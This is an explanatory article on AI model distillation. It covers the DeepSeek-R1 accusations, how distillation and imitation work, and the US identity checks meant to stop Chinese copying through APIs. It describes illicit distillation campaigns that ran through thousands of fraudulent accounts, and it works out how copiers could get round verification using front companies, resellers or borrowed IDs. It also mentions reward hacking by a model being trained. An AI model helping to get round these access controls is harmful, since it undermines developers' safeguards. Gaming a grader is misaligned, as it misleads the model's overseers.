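# How US AI developers restricted access to their models to stop Chinese distillation after DeepSeek-R1

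## Distillation, DeepSeek-R1 and the accusations of January 2025

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Language model developers do it routinely, mostly using their own models as teachers. It became a source of dispute between US and Chinese companies in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that competed with the best American models at mathematics and programming. Within days OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. US developers have since restricted access to their models by introducing identity checks, hiding the models' reasoning, and searching for and banning accounts that seemed to be harvesting answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also barred companies under Chinese control. Most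 published figures on this kind of distillation come from the companies that complain of it or from unnamed sources in news reports.

### How distillation works

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training (DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, has 671 billion). During training, the model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. A request and its answer are called an exchange. Some models, including R1, write out long reasoning, with false starts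 and corrections, before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

A customer of an API never touches the weights. The customer does receive text, though, and text is what language models train on. To distil a model, a developer collects questions, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest as if a person had written them. If $q$ is a question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to lower the quantity

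$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The sum is large where the student would have written something else, and it shrinks as the student comes to write what the teacher wrote.

DeepSeek printed some real training items in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), its paper in *Nature*. One item asks for the only positive integer $n$ for which a certain minimum sum is a whole number. The teacher model's trace reduces the sum to $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, flags this as suspiciously simple and rechecks the steps. It then sets the root equal to a whole number $m$, factors the equation into $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$, tries the factor pairs of 289 and finds $m = 145$ and $n = 12$. The question,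 the trace and the tidy solution that follows make up one training item. A student model gains almost nothing from the answer alone and much more from the trace, which is a worked example of reducing a problem, doubting the result and checking it. DeepSeek's collection holds about 805,000 such items, and the mathematical ones average about 6,100 tokens.

DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher. It sampled the reasoning items from an earlier version of R1, kept only those with correct answers, and used them to train R1 further. It then trained six smaller models on the same items, starting from open models of the Qwen family (made by Alibaba) and the Llama family (made by Meta). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories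 use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

The dispute is about permission. Illicit distillation, which official documents also call "malicious" or "adversarial", is the distillation of a company's model without its permission, usually against its terms of service. It uses the formula above and the same training code as permitted distillation. The differences are who owns the teacher and what the student's developer agreed to when it opened an account.

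### What R1 was

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, built on V3's base version, a month later. The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first stage of training that used no worked solutions. The model attempted each problem sixteen times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

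R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore had V3 rewrite several thousand of them in a cleaner style, trained on those, and then did further rounds of supervised and reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Nature* that the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

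DeepSeek's claimed training cost caused as much surprise as the scores. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, wrote in late 2026 that DeepSeek had put the cost at just $6 million while American companies were spending tens of millions. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and technology stocks together lost nearly $1 trillion.

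The figure of about $6 million was for V3's base. DeepSeek gave no figure for the step from V3 to R1 until September 2025, when it reported $294,000. That sum is 147,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes V3 itself and the trial runs on a smaller model, which used other chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, disputed the earlier figure. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, he held that V3 was less cheap than people thought and did not change the economics of language models.

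DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights, and by September 2025 users had done so 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. This was awkward for American companies that sold access to comparable models, and it made R1's origins a question with a lot of money at stake. If R1 owed its skill to OpenAI's answers, its price was a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model from scratch, because OpenAI had already paid for part of the work.

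### The accusations and DeepSeek's answers

The fullest early account is Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (29 January 2025), which relies on anonymous sources. The sources said that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft told OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the two companies then blocked the suspicious accounts.

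On 28 January David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the first public accusation from the White House, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He gave no details. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports him as saying that OpenAI had the evidence. OpenAI's own statement was more careful, saying that groups in China were working to replicate advanced US models and that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". But the company told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence. *DeepSeek's AI distillation theft* (South China Morning Post, 2025) relays that report, in which the accusation covers both V3 and R1, and adds that distillation is common across the industry.

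OpenAI did not publish its evidence, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out at the time. The accusation combines three claims that need separate proof: that someone took an unusual volume of answers, that DeepSeek was responsible, and that the answers were used to train V3 or R1. Microsoft's observation, if the anonymous accounts of it are accurate, is substantial evidence for the first claim. On the second, Bloomberg's sources said only that Microsoft suspected the account holders were linked to DeepSeek. The public learned nothing about what happened to the data afterwards. The activity preceded both releases, which fits the accusation, but many customers draw large volumes of answers from an API for ordinary reasons.

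DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg. Its preprint's use of the word "distilled" caused some confusion, because it refers to small Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs.

DeepSeek gave a proper answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the supplement, DeepSeek states that it trained V3's base only on web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI. But it concedes that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

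Outside experts found the rebuttal fairly persuasive. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, could not be entirely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method showed that it worked well enough without them. His point is strong as far as it goes. If a program that checks answers can raise a model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on its own, R1's reasoning can be explained without OpenAI's traces.

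The source of the rest of R1's training material remains unsettled. DeepSeek's denials concern the base model's pre-training and the reasoning examples. As worded, neither covers the roughly 200,000 examples of other kinds (writing, translation, factual questions) that R1 also trained on, for which the supplement refers back to V3's own training set. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who thought that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. That is true of the method and the weights, but much less so of the data.

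In January 2025, the accusation against R1 was plausible, but no proof had been published. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had run more than 150,000 exchanges through Claude, and US agencies made their own claims about R1 that year.

### The rules already in force

OpenAI could object under its existing terms. Its terms of use of March 2023 already barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). The version in force when R1 appeared, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), kept that ban. It also prohibited automatically extracting output and circumventing rate limits, which cap how much a customer may request in a given time. Customers agree to these terms when they open an account. A breach gives OpenAI grounds to close the account, but the terms don't stop customers who are willing to break them, and OpenAI has to notice the breach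 first.

A second barrier was geographical. OpenAI's list of supported countries excludes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ChatGPT was unavailable in China, but developers there could still reach OpenAI's models through the API, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* explains. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would begin blocking this traffic, which it presented as enforcing an existing policy. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives 9 July as the starting date. Chinese competitors, including Zhipu AI, promptly invited the affected developers to switch to their products, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

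A block of this kind depends on where traffic appears to come from, which doesn't reliably show who is sending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and could not work out which of his projects had caused it. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff pointed to China or Hong Kong, apparently because of one application that carried about 5% of his traffic. Failing to block the intended targets is a more serious error. Microsoft's researchers noticed the suspicious accounts in the autumn of 2024, after the block had begun. If those accounts belonged to DeepSeek, a filter on Chinese traffic had failed to keep out a Chinese company with a strong reason to get in.

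### Copied answers and stolen weights

Headlines about "theft" conflate distillation with stealing a model's weights, which is a quite different loss. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model and can run it on private machines indefinitely. The developer cannot see what the thief does with it, withdraw it, or prevent further training that removes its safeguards. To get the weights, the thief has to break into the developer's systems or find an insider to help.

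Someone who distills a model by copying its answers does so as a customer. Every exchange passes through the developer's API, which is how Microsoft could notice suspected copying in 2024. The developer can close the account at any time, but the copier keeps the answers already collected. The copier still has to find a base model, pay for computing and train a separate model, which will have its own weights and gaps in ability.

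OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks" and other attempts to get at the service's underlying components. A separate clause forbids, with some exceptions, using output to build competing models. The accusations of January 2025 were entirely about this use of output. They concerned data that left through the API, and neither OpenAI nor Sacks alleged that DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's weights.

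The two losses can still overlap. When a developer publishes the weights of a student, as DeepSeek did with R1 and its smaller models, whatever the student learned from its teacher becomes available to everyone, and the teacher's developer can't stop people from using it by closing accounts. In their safety statement, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that others can fine-tune a public model in ways that compromise its built-in protections. A company can keep its own weights secure and still have some of its model's ability become freely available, depending on how much a student can learn from answers alone.

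## What a rival can learn from another model's answers

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model gains most of its knowledge from trillions of tokens of web pages and books (14.8 trillion for V3). In post-training, which uses far less data, it learns to answer questions, reason at length and use tools. Developers mostly use another model's answers in post-training, where they can serve as examples to copy, grades for the new model's own attempts, or records of how a stronger model carries out a long task.

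### Example answers and the missing probabilities

The simplest use is supervised fine-tuning, which lowers the loss $L$ given earlier. A company that distils its own model can use a better loss. At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The model's owner can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them:

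$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p^{*}(v \mid c_t)\, \log p(v \mid c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the question plus the answer so far, $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $p^{*}$ is the teacher's probability, and $p$ is the student's.

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.6, "so" 0.3 and "but" 0.1. The owner trains the student on all three numbers. An API customer receives only one word, such as "therefore", and trains on it with a loss that treats the other two as equally wrong. Over many draws, the customer's loss averages out to the owner's, because the teacher produces each word in proportion to its probability. The customer can in principle learn the same thing, but needs many more answers and pays for each one.

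Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this matching of probabilities as knowledge distillation in 2015. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in a February 2026 Interconnects newsletter post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that nobody can do it through an API, which doesn't expose the necessary probabilities. He thinks "synthetic data" better describes what Chinese laboratories get from American models.

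### Traces, grades and records of work

Training on reasoning traces uses the same loss as training on bare answers, but the model learns far more from them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason to prefer traces even to human-written solutions, which often leave out the reflection and checking needed to solve the problem. OpenAI and Google now hide their models' full traces from customers.

A teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning, the method that produced R1-Zero. In simplified form, this training raises

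$$\sum_{i} A_i \log p(o_i \mid q),$$

where $o_i$ is the student's own $i$-th attempt at question $q$, and $A_i$ is its score relative to the other attempts. The text now comes from the student, and the grader supplies only the scores. A program can score mathematics. An essay needs a judge, and DeepSeek used V3. It showed V3 pairs of answers, asked for a verdict on each pair four times with the order shuffled, averaged the verdicts and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a scoring model on the 66,000 pairs that remained.

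A rival can use a stronger model to grade answers better than its own model can. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which are written marking schemes. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude was scoring attempts live during a training run, because the requests came through such scattered access. A known weakness of grading by a model is that the model being trained may learn to get high marks without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw the scoring model's marks keep rising while results on programming problems fell, and it confined this kind of training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

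Records of tool use and coding are the newest material for distillation. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, editing code, running the tests and trying again when they fail. A record of the session includes each decision and the situation that prompted it, and a student model can train on these decisions as it would on any other answer. The teacher model can also write the tasks, which reinforcement learning needs in large numbers. According to Anthropic, two of the Chinese companies it accused, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, mainly sought agent skills and coding. Lambert found this understandable because he thought no other model in early 2026 quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, though he expected that lead to shrink within months.

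### The imitation experiments of 2023

In early 2023 many people in the technology industry thought that a small open model could match ChatGPT by training on its answers. The developers of one of these models, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

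On tests with fixed answers, however, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes a decline. These tests covered factual questions, general knowledge and coding. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before imitation and 15% afterwards, against 31% for ChatGPT. The imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. The imitators also learned to decline toxic requests, as ChatGPT does.

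Narrow copying worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the test, and trained the same 13-billion-weight model on those alone. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing more than half the gap. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has, so broad imitation of ChatGPT fails when the base model is weak, and that a larger base model helps more than extra answers.

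That conclusion reassured companies whose base models were well ahead. But Gudibande and colleagues added that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's manner and behaviour. In 2023 open base models were far behind ChatGPT, but DeepSeek later reported that V3's base model scored 87.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 87.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The imitators of 2023 had also trained their models on ordinary conversations, which had none of the long reasoning that models began to write in late 2024.

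### Students of reasoning models

DeepSeek's six small distilled models were the first large demonstration of what reasoning traces could do, since DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on them. The version built on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0%, and it did worse than the distilled version on every other test DeepSeek reported. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

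Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few reasoning traces are enough to improve a model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and recorded the traces and answers that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model gave. They discarded badly formatted items and any question that a Qwen model could already solve without fine-tuning, then picked 1,000 hard questions across 50 subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, marked the Qwen answers and sorted the questions by subject, so a second American model influenced which questions were chosen but wrote none of the training text. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the 1,000 items took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini.

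Two of the side experiments suggest how so little data could have such a large effect. Training on all 59,000 items gave 53.3%, only one AIME problem better than training on the selected thousand. Only 53.6% of the thousand answers were correct, so the student can't have gained mainly from right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model had already been exposed to a lot of reasoning in pre-training and that the traces merely activated it, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning. If so, the thousand traces would have done much less for a weaker base model.

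They then raised the score to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it think for longer. Gemini's traces account for the earlier rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, but less clearly for this one. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that scores rise with permitted thinking time whether or not a model has trained on another model's traces, and that most of the effect comes from cutting the thinking short at the low end of the range.

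Other groups did similar experiments at about the same time. The table compares four student models, each with 32 billion weights, with their teachers, using scores that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled. The Qwen model that s1 started from scored 49.0% on GPQA, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024, student / teacher | GPQA, student / teacher |
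|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% / 60.0% | 56.6% / not measured |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 17,000 | 43.3% / 50.0% | 56.8% / 54.5% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% / 79.8% | 58.1% / 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% / 79.8% | 62.1% / 71.5% |

On the AIME, each student scored somewhat below its teacher, and better teachers produced better students. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a seven-point gap is two problems, but R1's two students did better than the other two, and the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored nine points higher than the other. On GPQA, the students finished within six points of one another regardless of teacher, and R1's students scored well below R1. Science questions depend more on stored knowledge than mathematics does, and a model with 32 billion weights has less room for it than one with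 671 billion. DeepSeek's smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but scored 33.8% on GPQA, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%.

### Where the gains stop

Experts disagree about whether a student model can surpass its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's ability roughly bounds what imitation can reach, and the AIME columns above are consistent with this. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects, noting that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. The table is weak evidence against his argument because its students trained by copying alone, and DeepSeek noted that adding reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially.

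Reinforcement learning is also where another model's answers help least, because its formula uses the student's own attempts $o_i$, and another model's text cannot replace them. The student's developer has to generate every attempt on its own chips, which Lambert says takes most of the computation. As laboratories come to rely on reinforcement learning for their best models, other models' answers cover a smaller part of the work. Lambert also reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and he regards distilling well as a research problem in itself.

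Most of the evidence concerns short problems whose answers a program can check. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, found that the training sets typically consist of mathematics or coding problems with verified reasoning traces from R1. Success on these problems is good evidence that a student model can learn a method of reasoning from text, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to work as an agent over many steps, the ability targeted by the largest campaigns that Anthropic described.

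### What the answers cost

Anthropic's count of the exchanges that three Chinese laboratories had with Claude, over 16 million, allows a rough estimate of price. Anthropic published neither the length of the answers nor what the accounts paid, so both have to be assumed. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens,

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}, \qquad 32{,}000 \times \$15 = \$480{,}000.$$

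DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3, nearly twelve times as much. But the comparison depends heavily on how many tokens each exchange used. Lambert guessed 10,000 to 25,000, since agent sessions are long, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same price per token, that would cost between $2.25 million and $6 million, and the upper figure is more than DeepSeek's.

The two sums also cover different things. The $480,000 covers only the text of the answers. It excludes the customer's prompts, which an API also charges for and which can be longer than the answers in agent work. It leaves out any reseller's margin, the staff who design the questions and filter the results, and, most importantly, the base model and the computing needed to train it on the answers. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the rental value of the chips for V3's training run, and excludes salaries, earlier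 research and trial runs. A company without a good base model could spend the $480,000 and get roughly the same results as the imitators of 2023.

A fairer comparison is with the step from V3 to R1, which DeepSeek said cost $294,000. It spent $202,000 of that on the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and only $10,000 on generating examples for fine-tuning. DeepSeek could therefore make its own reasoning data for less than the assumed price of Claude's answers, as long as it had the chips. Lambert thinks the real attraction of an API is that it lets Chinese laboratories use someone else's chips, since they cannot buy as many as they want. He adds that getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

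The amount of data a rival collects is only a rough guide to how much it gains. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens and thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, so he believes the two larger campaigns could have meaningfully improved a model's post-training. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost about $4,500 on the assumptions above, and he expected them to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. A small set of traces can help more when the student model has never trained on long reasoning traces, as in the s1 experiment, where 1,000 traces nearly doubled a score. DeepSeek already had R1 and several hundred thousand traces of its own.

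### How Chinese organisations use it

The broadest look at actual practice is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026) and The Straits Times (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) carried it in mid-November 2026. Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material.

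The papers that Reuters describes cover several of these uses. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several agents, then training a smaller model to do the planning.

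A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that distillation was appealing because a Chinese team could make one expensive query to an American model and reuse the answer in training as often as it liked. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

An earlier Reuters review, from July 2026, covered more than 80 papers and patents, many from military institutions. According to C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), it drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Researchers in a unit of the People's Liberation Army had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the finished system could run entirely inside military networks.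 At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, a team used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a text classifier that monitors social media. These are narrow tasks of the kind Gudibande and colleagues found easy to copy, and neither needed a leading model, since GPT-3.5 was already several years old.

Jamestown's Sunny Cheung, who analysed over 60 of the papers, thinks their larger aim is to move the costly reasoning of Western models into small systems that the Chinese military controls. The papers are good evidence that researchers are trying to do this, but weaker evidence of how well it works or what the leading laboratories do. Moonshot, for one, denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

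Neither review found an official order to copy American models, but Chinese government documents do promote distillation as a technique. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Chinese developers seem less sure than their government that the practice is acceptable. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese AI companies had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins.

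## Identity checks for access to advanced models

In the Fox News interview in which he accused DeepSeek, David Sacks also predicted that leading AI companies would soon take steps against distillation, and said this would "slow down some of these copycat models" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some API customers to provide a government identity document before using its newest models. OpenAI presented the scheme, called Verified Organization, as a measure against unsafe use, but many customers and some of the press saw it as a response to DeepSeek.

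### How an organisation verified itself

In OpenAI's API, an organisation is an account with one or more owners, whether it belongs to a large company or a single programmer. One owner had to verify it personally. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the owner needed a valid government ID from a country the API supports, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI accepted IDs from over 200 countries. Its API does not support China, so a Chinese passport should not have qualified. OpenAI also warned that some organisations would not be eligible, without saying which.

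An unhappy customer described the identity check in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The organisation's owner started the check in its settings, where OpenAI required a payment method even from customers with prepaid credit. OpenAI then sent the owner to Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona did not accept uploaded files, so the owner photographed the physical ID with a camera and then took one or more selfies. Persona usually checks the details on the ID against official databases, checks that the selfie shows a live person, and compares the face with the photo on the ID.

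OpenAI's support staff explained in another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, that verification would fail if an organisation had triggered an "integrity flag", even if its ID was valid. OpenAI also gave some established customers access without ID, based on factors such as the account's age and billing history. So OpenAI was combining the ID check with its own assessment of each account, which customers could not see.

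### What verification unlocked

Within days of starting the scheme, OpenAI applied it to o3, then its strongest reasoning model, and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI sorts API customers into five usage tiers, largely by how much they have paid. Customers in the lower three tiers had to verify to use either model. Those in the top two mostly had to verify only for some features. According to help text that a customer quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, verification gave access to streaming for o3 and reasoning summaries for o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. Streaming delivers an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the reasoning trace.

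Later that month OpenAI released an image generator, gpt-image-1. An error message posted in *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?* shows that OpenAI refused access to an unverified customer in the top tier. When GPT-5 followed in the summer, customers reported in a forum thread on GPT-5 and streaming that ordinary requests worked without verification. A developer's error message in *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?* shows that reasoning summaries required it.

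| Model, 2025 | What an unverified organisation could get |
|---|---|
| o3 | Tiers 1–3: nothing. Tiers 4–5: mostly full answers, but no streaming and no reasoning summaries |
| o4-mini | Tiers 1–3: nothing. Tiers 4–5: mostly full answers, but no reasoning summaries |
| gpt-image-1 | Nothing, even in tier 5 |
| GPT-5 | Full answers, but no streaming and no reasoning summaries |

The table relies heavily on customers' reports, which were not wholly consistent. One customer could not reach GPT-5 even with streaming turned off. Another could use the later GPT-5.2 Pro but not GPT-5, and asked about it in *Why do some models require verification?*, where the replies were conflicting guesses. If the GPT-5 row is right, someone copying GPT-5 who wanted only its final answers did not have to verify their identity.

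### The scheme in late 2026

OpenAI has since widened the scheme and tightened the limit on reusing an ID. As of November 2026, according to its help page *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for identity verification, business verification or both before giving access to "certain products, features, models, or programs", which the page does not list. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the company for risk.

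OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block access after further attempts. By August 2026, it had dropped its rule that an ID could be used again after 90 days. It still requires the original physical document and refuses scans, digital IDs and mobile driving licences. Staff cannot override a failed result, but a customer who fails keeps whatever access the account had.

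OpenAI also requires separate approval for some sensitive abilities. Its *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, both open only to defenders it has approved.

### OpenAI's reason and the link to distillation

OpenAI wrote on the original support page that a "small minority" of developers were intentionally breaking its usage policies, and that it was adding verification "to mitigate unsafe use of AI". The usage policies deal mainly with harmful uses. OpenAI's ban on training competing models is in its terms of use, so the stated reason, read literally, does not cover distillation.

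The press linked the identity check to distillation by mentioning it alongside earlier events. Singh suggested that it might also help prevent theft of intellectual property and cited Bloomberg's January report on the suspected extraction by a group linked to DeepSeek. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* mentioned the same report, but OpenAI did not answer the reporter's question about which threats had prompted the check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) noted that the check followed OpenAI's removal of accounts from China and North Korea. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed protection from IP theft among the likely reasons, along with blocking developers in hostile countries, enforcing rate limits and tracing dangerous requests to real people. None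 of these accounts quotes OpenAI as saying that it introduced the check to stop distillation.

The choice of features is better, though mixed, evidence of a motive. Restricting reasoning summaries makes sense if the worry is distillation, because they are the closest thing to a reasoning trace that OpenAI gives its customers. An image generator is a more obvious risk for fake pictures than for copying a language model. Neither worry easily explains restricting streaming, because customers get the same words without it. OpenAI may have wanted the chance to inspect a whole answer before releasing it, but it has not said so.

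OpenAI has confirmed that it acts against distillation by monitoring how customers behave once they have access, which is separate from checking who they are. Semafor reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company used machine learning and human review to look for warning signs, namely customers scoring the model's responses, trying to extract its reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. He said that OpenAI had outlined the process in a letter to Congress that February.

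### Many small accounts and one large one

The limit of one organisation per ID works best against a copier who spreads requests over many accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the three campaigns it described in February 2026. Those accounts used Claude, but suppose that the copiers had needed a verified OpenAI organisation for each. Under the rules of April 2025, opening all of them within one quarter would have taken 24,000 people's IDs. Spreading the work over four quarters would have allowed them to use each ID four times, so

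$$\frac{24{,}000}{4} = 6{,}000$$

IDs would have been enough. Under the 2026 rules, distillers would need 24,000 IDs however long they took, plus another person's ID for each account they replaced after OpenAI banned it.

Borrowed identities also cost money. The text of 16 million answers would cost about $480,000 on the lower of the two earlier estimates. At a hypothetical $20 each, 24,000 identities would double that. A well-funded laboratory could afford it, but it would also have to find 24,000 people willing to show their faces to a camera.

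A large customer needs only one ID. Sixteen million exchanges over a year is about one every two seconds, which is not unusual for a business with a popular product. A front company, set up in a supported country to hide the real customer, can have an employee with a genuine passport. It can probably pass business verification too, since it is registered and has an address and a tax number. OpenAI's list of required information does not cover who owns the company, although the risk screening might reveal it.

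Proxy resellers, which pass on other people's requests, create the same difficulty, because one verified account can serve many customers whom OpenAI never sees. OpenAI can verify those customers only if the intermediary cooperates. In the thread on GPT-5 and streaming, a customer of OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, reported having to connect a personal OpenAI account and then verify it through Persona.

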